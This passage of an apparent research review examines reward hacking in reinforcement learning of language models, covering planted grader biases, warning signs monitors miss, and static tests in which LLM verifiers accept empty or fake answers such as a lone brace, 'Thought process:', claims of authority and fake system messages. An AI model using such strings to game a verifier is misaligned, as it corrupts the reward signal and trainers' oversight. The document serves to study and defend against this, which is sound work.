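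Wang and colleagues planted four biases in each of two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct (a collection of detailed writing instructions). They defined the onset as the first training step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature exceeded set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common onset step.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (range over 12 definitions) | Odds ratio |
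|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing remarks | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words or phrases | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words or phrases | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The policy never exploited warm remarks on VerInstruct or the structural bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare for the policy to discover in time.

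The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Within each dataset, a lower ratio went with a later onset. This fits the leakage term in the analysis by Moya and colleagues, because training that favours good responses also favours whatever features they share. But six runs can't rule out the simpler explanation that self-praise took longer to find only because it was rare at the start.

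Once exploitation began, the share of responses with the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The three-part structure spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 made almost no difference to that pace. The structure was probably slower because it was hard for the policy to produce. When Wang and colleagues explicitly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the structure 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

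The exploits also damaged the skills that training was supposed to improve. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, and the three exploiting policies scored between 23.7 and 27.3. The damage would not have shown up on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses. There, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, and the policy trained without a bias scored 8.5.

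### Drift, surge and saturation

In a healthy run, the training reward and the trusted score rise together. The runs with a missing access rule showed that the direction of the curves is more informative than the gap between them.

When drift is slow, training looks healthy at first. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini graded Qwen3-8B during training, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded it on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. On medical questions, the scores from both graders rose until step 240. The score Claude gave then declined from 31.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising and eventually reached 72%. In science, Claude's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen by 21.5 points by step 600. A fixed bias in either grader could explain a constant gap between the scores, but not one score falling while the other rises.

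In a sudden surge, the training reward jumps while accuracy collapses, as in Huang and colleagues' DeepScaleR run. The growth equation for a rare exploit produces this shape when one trick works on nearly every problem. Rubrics may instead favour drift, because the policy gains many small false credits on different criteria at different times.

Saturation means that the training reward has reached its ceiling and most groups provide no signal. It can follow successful learning, a widespread exploit or a check that was too easy from the start, and the training reward looks the same in all three cases. A saturated run may also be unstable. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* repeated its experiment, and one run that checked only the stated decision lost 0.094 against its control, about as much as a comparable padding run, while its training reward stayed at the maximum.

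### Warning signs and false alarms

A trusted score can fall even when the policy is not exploiting the verifier. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, one policy's trusted score collapsed to 0.401 while it trained on the exact reward, which has no verifier error to exploit. That run used earlier training settings that did not limit the size of each update. Its training reward also fell, which distinguishes it from exploitation, where the training reward stays high.

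**Response length** can change in either direction, as the accidental collapses showed. In one padding run, explanations shortened from 65 words to 57 while citing more features. In one run with the exact reward, they shortened from 65 to 54. A length monitor would have missed the exploit. It would also have flagged medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, where responses grew to 2.8 times their original length although the verifier and the panel largely agreed. That would have been a false alarm about the verifier, but it might have led someone to notice the incomplete rubrics.

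**KL divergence** surged in the collapse that Zhao and colleagues found, but there is little evidence that it works as a general alarm. Divergence also rises when a policy learns something useful. Only very low divergence is reassuring. The change in accepted errors is at most √(*K*/2), where *K* is the divergence over a whole response. When *K* is 2, this bound reaches 1 and rules nothing out. For a 500-token response, that is an average of only 0.004 per token.

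A jump in reward is a good reason to read some responses, especially if the policy had been improving slowly. But reward doesn't jump if the policy drifts slowly into exploiting the verifier, and it can also jump because the policy has learned to put correct answers in a form that a strict verifier recognises.

**Output diversity** fell in Yang and colleagues' drifting runs. Late in training, the policy relied on repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every response reached the length limit. The policy's average entropy, a measure of how varied its next-word choices are, was 0.295, against 0.347 in a run that used a modified reward and drifted less. These averages cover steps 300 to 600, after Claude's score had peaked, and the values at single steps are noisy, so entropy may confirm a problem without giving early warning. Successful training can also reduce diversity by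 concentrating the policy on a few correct solutions.

Another way to measure diversity is to count the groups in which every response earns the same reward. This count shows saturation but not its cause. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* trained on real access rules with the exact reward, and 85 of 150 steps produced no update because the task was too easy.

Comparing responses from different stages of training worked better than any general statistic. Counting the cited features made the padding obvious. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the problems, rubrics, responses and total rewards from their six exploited runs, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early and late responses, guessed what had changed, and measured that feature at intermediate steps to find the onset. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average and cost about five cents per run.

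A simpler monitor missed three of the six exploits. It judged a few responses from each of 16 steps without comparing the steps, and showing it the rewards didn't help. Neither result gives a false-alarm rate, because all six runs contained an exploit. The agent's success doesn't contradict the proof by Moya and colleagues about training records, because the agent also used the rubrics and its own knowledge of good responses.

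### Why step counts don't compare

A training step can involve a handful of responses or several thousand, so the table converts each reported onset into the number of responses sampled by that point.

| Run | What marks the onset | Step | Responses per step | Responses sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, sufficiency check | Citations exceed those in all unexploited runs | By 50 | 8 | Up to 400 |
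| Wang and colleagues, earliest planted bias | Bonus and feature pass thresholds | 68 | At least 20 | At least 1,400 |
| Wang and colleagues, latest planted bias | Bonus and feature pass thresholds | 478 | At least 20 | At least 9,600 |
| Yang and colleagues, science | Claude's score peaks | About 200 | About 1,000 | About 200,000 |
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | Claude's score peaks | 240 | About 1,000 | About 240,000 |
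| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, medicine | HealthBench score peaks | 200 | About 2,000 | About 400,000 |
| Huang and colleagues, WebInstruct-Verified | Training reward leaves GPT-4o's | About 200 | 8,192 | About 1.6 million |
| Huang and colleagues, Skywork-OR1 | Training reward leaves GPT-4o's | 400 | 8,192 | About 3.3 million |
| Huang and colleagues, DeepScaleR | Training reward leaves GPT-4o's | About 450 | 8,192 | About 3.7 million |

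The figures of about 1,000 and 2,000 are estimates based on the number of questions, the passes through them and the length of the run. For example, 12,519 medical questions, with five passes and 16 responses per question, make about a million responses over roughly 480 steps, or about 2,000 per step. The figure of 20 is a minimum because Wang and colleagues measured how common a feature was only at steps with at least 20 top-scoring responses.

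Step 200 appears three times in the table, but the number of responses generated by that point ranges from about 200,000 to 1.6 million. A run with 16 responses per step would have generated only 3,200. A small experiment that shows no exploitation for 200 steps has therefore given its policy far fewer chances to find a rare exploit than a large run of the same length.

Counting responses helps compare those chances, but it doesn't put the runs on a common scale, because once an exploit appears regularly, its growth depends on the number and size of the updates. Sampling ten times as many responses per step makes each update less noisy, but not ten times larger. The learning rate was 0.000001 in the runs by Yang and colleagues and about four times that in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

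The starting behaviour also matters. The padding policies already cited five or six features per explanation, so they only had to do more of what they did in every response, unlike a policy that almost never writes a lone brace.

The measured onset can also shift substantially depending on how it is defined. In the run that rewarded a three-part structure, changing the thresholds moved onset from step 301 to step 443. The peak in a trusted score is a separate event, and it can come much later than the first errors the verifier accepts. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical verifier, the panel was already rejecting 39% of new credits at the first measurement, long before the HealthBench score peaked at step 200.

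## What verifiers accept when handed empty or irrelevant answers

A training run reveals only the exploits that one policy happened to find, and only after the computation is done. A static test requires no training and much less computation. The tester chooses text that can't be a correct answer, such as a lone brace, submits it as the response to hundreds or thousands of problems, and counts how often the verifier accepts it. Nobody has to label the responses, because every acceptance is a false positive.

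### Ten short strings

After their training run collapsed, Zhao and colleagues tested ten existing verifiers with ten short strings. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each string as the answer to 18,252 problems from five collections. Three of the collections were mathematical, namely GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems) and AIME (a harder competition).

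Seven of the verifiers were general-purpose models. Their prompt contained the question, the reference answer, and instructions to reply with only YES or NO and to choose NO if the solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". The three specialised verifiers used their own prompts. Omni-Judge writes a short report on each answer, and Multi-sub RM is a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to output YES or NO. The table shows the percentage of empty answers that each verifier accepted.

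| Verifier | All five collections | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Worst string and collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
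| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
| general-verifier | 9.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Acceptance rates vary widely between strings, which the averages don't show. On AIME problems, general-verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted the sentence about solving the problem step by step 53.6% of the time but a comma only 0.3% of the time. Small changes in wording can also matter, as GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" on 36.6% of the GSM8K problems and "The solution" on 7.6%. A verifier's average therefore depends heavily on which strings the tester included, and a policy needs only one string that works to exploit the verifier.

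A verifier's accuracy on real answers is a poor predictor of how often it accepts empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human judgments on 500 responses more closely than Qwen2.5-7B did (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 versus 0.80), but it accepted about five times as many empty answers.

Multi-sub RM's low acceptance rate is surprising because it was trained on 160,000 verdicts by Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts two thirds of empty answers. But those verdicts were on a model's attempts to answer real questions, so Multi-sub RM probably had little chance to learn this weakness. The result also shows that fine-tuning a verifier doesn't have to make it easier to fool.

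### Answers that claim to be correct

Huang and colleagues built a broader test after seeing a policy exploit R1-Distill-Verifier. They defined 13 types of fake answer and submitted one example of each as an answer to 471 DeepScaleR problems. Two of the types, lone symbols and random characters, came from their collapsed training run. Most of the others are assertions that the answer is correct or instructions to accept it. An "adversarial prefix", for example, is a claim of authority such as "Based on my training data, this is definitely correct."

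The table gives the percentage accepted for five of the types and the average over all 13.

| Verifier | Claim of authority | Empty explanation | Lone symbol | Random characters | Fake system message | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.9 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 4.5 | 37.8 | 18.9 | 5.1 | 32.1 | 12.0 |
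| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 21.7 | 25.5 | 23.6 | 20.8 | 1.7 | 12.3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 35.0 | 27.6 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| general-verifier | 22.1 | 28.5 | 5.9 | 18.1 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

R1-Distill-Verifier was more vulnerable on average than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model it was fine-tuned from. The largest increase was in its acceptance of fake system messages, which rose from 1.7% to 32.5%. But it accepted random characters half as often, even though they were one of the two exploits that the policy found in training. The two models also received different prompts, so these changes can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

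Both xVerify models rejected nearly everything, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to the models' direct verdicts. But in the ten-string test, Qwen2.5-72B and both Llama models also had to reply with a single word. Multi-sub RM and xVerify were trained to give direct verdicts on large sets of labelled answers, and this training may explain their resistance.

Averaging over several examples of one type of answer can hide a serious weakness in a verifier. Because training reinforces particular strings rather than types, Lyu and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' test on the same 471 problems with a single fixed string per type. The acceptance rate for a single string differed from the average for its type by up to 67 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of lone symbols in the original test, which mixed braces with commas, dashes and asterisks, but 69% when every answer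 was an opening brace.

### Newer models

Newer models are not reliably safer. Lyu and colleagues tested two open Qwen models released in 2026 with the same prompt and settings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone brace on 84.7% of the problems, but "Thought process:" on only 3.2% and almost nothing else. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, the word "True" on 0.4% and none of the other twelve strings. The two models differ in size and architecture as well as age, so the improvement may not come from newer training. A short test could also easily mislead, because Qwen3.6 would have looked nearly perfect on a list of strings without a brace.

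*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested the ten strings from Zhao and colleagues on more models and counted a problem as a failure if *any* of the ten passed. This failure rate is always at least as high as the rate for the most successful single string. On MATH, it was 89% for Qwen3-4B, 83% for Qwen3-30B and 68% for Llama 3.3 70B. On AIME, Llama 3.3 failed on 33% of the problems, whereas the older Llama 3 70B had accepted one string alone on 95%. Unless the difference in test set-up explains the gap, the newer Llama is a clear improvement on AIME.

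Li and colleagues found that none of the ten strings fooled general-verifier on any mathematics problem, but Zhao and colleagues found that one of them fooled it on 87% of AIME problems. Li and colleagues' method may explain the difference. They computed whether a verifier's first output word was more likely to be "Yes" or "No", but general-verifier normally writes some reasoning before its verdict, so its first word may be a poor guide to the verdict it would have reached.

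### Why the same large model looks weak and strong

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the empty answers in one study and 1.2% of the fake answers in the other, so the studies give opposite impressions of whether a larger verifier is safer.

Both tests found lower acceptance rates at 7 to 14 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion. In the test by Huang and colleagues, the average rate for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models falls from 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters to 3.7% at 7 billion and 2.2% at 14 billion. In the ten-string test by Zhao and colleagues, rates were high at 1.5 to 3 billion and low at 7 to 14 billion. Their smallest model, with 0.5 billion, had the lowest rate of all, but its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with GPT-4o's. Above 14 billion, the rate climbs again in the ten-string test but stays low in Huang and colleagues' test.

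A difference in the prompts could produce this pattern. Zhao and colleagues showed every general-purpose model the question, while Huang and colleagues left it out for their untuned models. If large models do tend to check their own solution instead of the policy's response, smaller models should make this mistake less often because they solve fewer problems, and a model that never sees the question can't make it.

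The table shows how the average acceptance rates for the ten strings changed when Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their prompt.

| Collection | 72B with question | 72B without | 7B with question | 7B without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 |

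Without the question, the large model's rates on mathematics fall to between 0% and 2.8%, close to the 1.2% that Huang and colleagues measured on mathematics problems, also without the question. This makes the prompt the most likely explanation for the disagreement, but nobody has confirmed it by running the 72-billion-parameter model on the same strings and problems with both studies' prompts. The two studies' strings barely overlap, and Huang and colleagues also warn the model against nonsensical answers and let it write before giving its verdict. The warning alone seems unlikely to explain the gap, because the other study's prompt included an instruction to reject incomplete solutions and models accepted them anyway.

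Other results fit less well with the idea that the verifier solves the problem itself. If that were the main reason verifiers accept these answers, they should accept fewer as problems get harder to solve. This holds for Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and o1, which accepted most often on GSM8K and least often on AIME among the three mathematics collections. But Llama 3 8B accepted 82% of empty answers on AIME problems, few of which it could have solved. Claude 4 Sonnet, which Zhao and colleagues had seen solving questions on its own, accepted far more often on AIME than on GSM8K.

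Some models accept empty answers even when the prompt leaves out the question. Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of them on NaturalReasoning, and Qwen3.6 accepted the lone brace. These models may be taking the missing content from the reference answer, which removing the question does not prevent. R1-Distill-Verifier did this when it turned a brace into a set containing 0.3. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports something similar from a test that replaced students' answers with constant strings. Given only the word "solution", the grader sometimes reconstructed a correct justification from the reference and graded that.

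The results for Qwen2.5-7B and the string "Thought process:" show how much the rest of the prompt can matter.

| Question shown? | What the verifier writes | Problems | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Verdict only | MATH | 24.2% |
| No | Verdict only | MATH | 12.1% |
| Yes | Reasoning, then verdict, with five votes | MATH | 58.0% |
| No | Up to 1,024 tokens, including verdict | DeepScaleR | 86% |

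The 86% comes from Lyu and colleagues, who used Huang and colleagues' question-free prompt, including its warning about nonsense. The problems also differ, so the table doesn't isolate a cause. But it does show that a question-free prompt isn't a general safeguard. A false-positive rate depends on the model, its prompt, and its output format, so a trainer who changes any of them needs to test again.

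However, if the policy answers a multiple-choice question with only a letter and the reference answer is the option's text, a verifier can't match the two without the question. Zhao and colleagues recommend removing the question for mathematics but not for general reasoning, where the verifier often needs it.

### Reasoning and voting

Zhao and colleagues prompted four verifier models to reason step by step, sampled five verdicts and used the majority. The table shows the average acceptance rate before and after these changes.

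| Collection | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 → 95.5 | 12.8 → 87.6 | 83.4 → 96.7 | 79.1 → 77.9 |
| MATH | 78.7 → 81.0 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 85.6 → 42.5 |
| AIME | 54.0 → 38.1 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 89.1 → 57.4 | 82.0 → 7.9 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 → 5.3 | 9.0 → 34.6 | 66.2 → 43.4 | 55.0 → 30.8 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 → 34.5 | 15.2 → 23.9 | 76.6 → 66.8 | 83.0 → 48.4 |

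Asking the models to reason step by step helped Llama 3 8B on every benchmark, though hardly at all on GSM8K, and harmed Qwen2.5-7B on all of them. With this request, all four models accepted more than three quarters of the empty answers on the easy GSM8K problems. The request may encourage a model to solve the problem itself, which it can easily do on GSM8K. It will often fail on AIME, where three of the four models accepted fewer empty answers than they did without the request.

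Voting can't correct a mistake that a verifier makes most of the time. If its five verdicts on an answer were independent, a majority vote would lower a 30% chance of acceptance to about 16%, but raise a 70% chance to about 84%. The real verdicts were probably far from independent, since they were sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps a model close to its most probable output. The experiment also doesn't test voting and reasoning separately, so either could be responsible for a given change.

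In the test by Huang and colleagues, the distilled R1 models, which are trained to reason at length, accepted more fake answers on average than ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size at 1.5 billion parameters (12.3% against 6.2%) and 7 billion (8.6% against 3.7%). They accepted slightly fewer at 14 billion (1.6% against 2.2%) and 32 billion (1.8% against 2.6%). Perhaps fake answers disrupt small models' reasoning more easily, although the two families differ in more than their reasoning.

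### Verifiers that failed the test but survived training

A low acceptance rate on a static test is only weak evidence that a verifier will resist exploitation during training. Even if a verifier rejects a string on all 471 problems, its true acceptance rate for that string could be as high as about 0.6%, and the test may not include the string that a policy eventually finds. Qwen2.5-72B did better than any other general-purpose model in the test by Huang and colleagues. But it was also the verifier, with the question included in its prompt, in the run that ended with a policy writing only "Thought Process:".

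A high acceptance rate doesn't reliably predict exploitation either. General-verifier accepted more than a fifth of the claims of authority and empty explanations, yet Huang and colleagues trained against it on three datasets and saw no exploitation. They also saw none when training against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which accepted between a fifth and a quarter of the claims of authority, empty explanations, lone symbols and random characters. They suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to learn the exploits and warn that a stronger one might.

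In Lyu and colleagues' single-string tests, lone symbols in general fooled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B nearly as often as they fooled R1-Distill-Verifier. But the opening brace, which the policy used in the collapsed run, fooled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B 13% of the time and R1-Distill-Verifier 63% of the time. If the time to collapse is inversely proportional to this rate, a collapse at step 450 with R1-Distill-Verifier would come at about step 2,200 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, long after the run had ended. This comparison doesn't account for how often the policy writes a lone brace, which it must sometimes do to exploit the weakness.

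## Predicting which flaw will be exploited

Even if a verifier accepts a lone brace most of the time, that flaw won't harm training if the policy never writes one. Lyu and colleagues tested whether measuring both the verifier and the policy before training is enough to predict which flaw the policy will exploit first.

The prediction is based on each pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded exploits expected per training step. The runs sampled 256 responses per step. If the policy writes a pattern in 4% of its responses and the verifier accepts it 63% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.63, or about 6.5. If the verifier accepts another pattern 90% of the time but the policy writes it in only 0.3% of responses, the exposure is about 0.7. The policy should exploit the first pattern sooner because it is rewarded about nine times as often, even though a static test would rank the second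 as the more serious flaw.

### Planting the patterns

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that trained on mathematics problems with integer answers. Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 families of fake answers. Thirteen came from the static test by Huang and colleagues, and the fourteenth consisted of reasoning openers such as "Thought process:".

The policy almost never writes responses from these families unprompted. Only 19 of 174,760 responses to the candidate problems did belong to one. Even a verifier that accepted all 19 would give an exposure below 0.03. Three control runs used the most vulnerable verifier without planted patterns, and none showed exploitation in 300 steps.

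Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities artificially by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with fake ones. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The team made three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages so that every family appeared once at each level. Without the rotation, the patterns the policy wrote most might also have been the ones that fooled the verifier most, making the two causes hard to separate.

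They then measured the two parts of the exposure, propensity and the false-positive rate. They estimated propensity by sampling 4,000 responses from each version of the policy on each set of problems, and took the false-positive rates from their single-string tests.

The main experiment used four verifiers: R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the untuned DeepSeek model it came from, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and xVerify-0.5B-I. Three more (general-verifier, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) were used to test whether the findings held for other verifiers. The verifier alone set the reward, with no rule-based check before it.

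Lyu and colleagues used two pools of problems: hard ones, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. They trained all three versions of the policy against each core verifier on both pools, for a total of 24 runs. The other three verifiers added nine runs on hard problems, and the controls brought the total to 36. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, and the researchers recorded every exposure before the run began.

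Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 evaluation problems twice. For each family, the researchers counted the outputs that a rule-based checker marked wrong but the verifier accepted. An *exploitation event* occurs when a family's share of the 200 outputs is at least five percentage points above its starting value in two consecutive evaluations. The first of those evaluations marks the onset.

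### The most exposed pattern came first

Twelve runs had an event, and in all twelve the policy first exploited the family with the highest exposure.

| Score used for the prediction | First exploited family ranked top, out of 12 runs | AUROC, 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 | 0.847 |
| Static accuracy of the verifier | cannot rank families | 0.379 |

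The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates families that the policy exploited from families that it didn't. It is the probability that an exploited family has a higher score than an unexploited one when both are picked at random from all the runs. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The false-positive rate does nearly as well as exposure on this measure because many of the comparisons are easy. For example, xVerify accepted almost nothing, so both scores rank its families near the bottom. It is harder to predict which of the 14 families in a run will be exploited first, and the family with the highest false-positive rate was first in only half the runs. In five of the twelve runs, the first exploited family had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

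Static accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance. Lyu and colleagues scored less accurate verifiers as riskier, and a value of 0.379 means that the exploited families tended to come from the more accurate verifiers. With only four core verifiers, this is weak evidence that accuracy does harm, but it agrees with the training runs by Huang and colleagues, where the policy exploited a verifier after fine-tuning had made it more accurate.

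No event in these runs involved a family with an exposure below 1.92. Of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems, 13 had a family at or above that level, and 12 of those 13 had an event. The one without an event used general-verifier. The other eight runs had no events.

Onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The line Lyu and colleagues fitted gives the onset step as about 280 divided by the exposure. A pattern with an exposure of 6.5 should take off around step 40, and one with an exposure of 0.7 only after step 400, by which time these runs had ended. Each family had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before its event. This narrow range suggests that any exploit needs a few hundred rewards to take hold.

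The twelve runs share only three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. Six later runs, each with its own starting policy, considerably strengthen the result.

### Predictions made in advance

In each of those six runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, which together made up 3.0% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that the policy wrote one pattern more often and the verifier accepted the other more often. The table gives the measurements for one of the two runs with each pair.

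| Verifier | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | First to be exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| | Empty explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Opening brace | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
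| | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs, and every onset fell within the predicted window. But the windows were wide. For an exposure of 3.3, the window ran from step 44 to 153, and the onset came at step 60. All six onsets came earlier than the central prediction, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

Lyu and colleagues trained only starting policies whose measurements reliably separated the two patterns, and dropped another pair because its measurements didn't. In the six runs, the higher exposure was between 2.3 and 3.8 times the lower, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when two exposures are close.

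In another test, Lyu and colleagues imitated a trainer who patches one flaw. They repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, and predicted each new outcome beforehand. Three of the four predictions were right. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run. When they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited against R1-Distill-Verifier, it moved to the one with the next highest exposure. Blocking the previously exploited pattern delayed the first event by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

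Exposure wrongly predicted that the policy would exploit fake system messages; it exploited claims of authority instead. The verifier accepted fake system messages only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's responses in general. Training reinforces a pattern only when it scores above the average response in its group, so fake system messages were barely reinforced.

That suggests a better score, which multiplies propensity by the advantage the pattern can expect. With *a* for the share of the starting policy's responses that the verifier accepts, it is

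propensity × (false-positive rate − *a*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*))

This score also gave the top rank to the first family exploited in each of the twelve main runs, with an AUROC of 0.993. But Lyu and colleagues treated it as a secondary analysis. It would also have predicted the failed case wrongly, because it ranked empty explanations highest there.

### Hard problems

All the events happened on hard problems. In 7 of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in their problem pool, the policy exploited the verifier on the hard problems but not the easy ones. On easy problems, families with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed flat.

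Early in training, the verifiers accepted the same share of fake answers, 14.7%, on easy and hard problems. But correct answers were more common on easy problems, which made the average reward there much higher and left an accepted exploit with less advantage. GRPO's division by the standard deviation widens this gap, but even without that step, an accepted exploit on a hard problem would have about twice the advantage it has on an easy one.

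The pools' different sources are a less likely explanation, because the acceptance rates differ about as much when the comparison includes only DeepScaleR problems. But Lyu and colleagues didn't train on hard and easy problems from a single source, which would have settled the question.

Work on other tasks supports part of this account. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of models that manipulate their training environment, found that hacking declines and then returns, and that the return depends strongly on how scarce legitimate reward is. *SimHack* trained models on programming problems and found that starting with the easy ones led to earlier hacking than many other orders. It suggests this happens because the difficult problems are then concentrated late in training, when correct solutions are too rare to compete much with the exploit.

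But easy tasks don't always protect against exploits. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model wrote short texts under formal constraints and earned a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". When the model had to satisfy every constraint at once, which it almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half of the responses by step 38. With a single constraint that it always satisfied, this took 47 steps. It took longest, 77 steps, with seven constraints that each earned partial credit.

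The difference probably comes from how the rewards combine. Prime Intellect added its bonus to the task reward, so a good text with "silver" scored higher than a good text without it. An answer verifier gives a reward of at most 1, so a fake answer can't score higher than a correct one. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues is more relevant to that kind of reward, and it suggests that the risk is greatest on problems the policy rarely solves. Those are also the problems a trainer most needs to keep, because the policy has the most to learn from them.

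### When another pattern takes over

Exposure describes the policy before training, so it predicts only the first exploit. In four of the two-pattern runs, the losing pattern had the higher false-positive rate. In three of them, that pattern had its own event 10, 20 or 130 steps after the winner's and had replaced the winner by step 300.

This fits how GRPO compares responses within a group. Once the winning pattern fills the groups, another pattern can gain only if the verifier accepts it more often and the policy still produces it. In the fourth run, the policy had already stopped producing the losing pattern, and the original winner remained dominant.

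Six runs in the study had a later event, and in each the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate. So propensity matters most at the start, while the false-positive rate becomes more important once exploitation is under way. A starting exposure below 1.92 does not rule out a takeover, since the three patterns that took over had starting exposures of 0.89 to 1.46.

### Why a vulnerable verifier went unexploited

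Exposure may explain why the untuned DeepSeek verifier did badly in static tests but held up during training in the study by Huang and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues ran the untuned verifier and its fine-tuned version against the same starting policies, so the propensities were the same in both runs of each pair.

| | Untuned DeepSeek model | R1-Distill-Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's real answers | 93.3% | 97.9% |
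| Accepts an opening brace | 13% | 63% |
| Accepts "Thought process:" | 37% | 61% |
| Hard-problem runs with exploitation | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With the untuned model, the highest exposure exceeded 1.92 for only one of the three starting policies, and exploitation occurred in that run. The verifier was therefore exploitable all along, but exploitation occurred only with a policy that wrote the right string often enough. This suggests that the run by Huang and colleagues stayed healthy because of low exposure and limited time, but doesn't prove it, because nobody measured how often their policy, a different and larger model, wrote lone braces before training.

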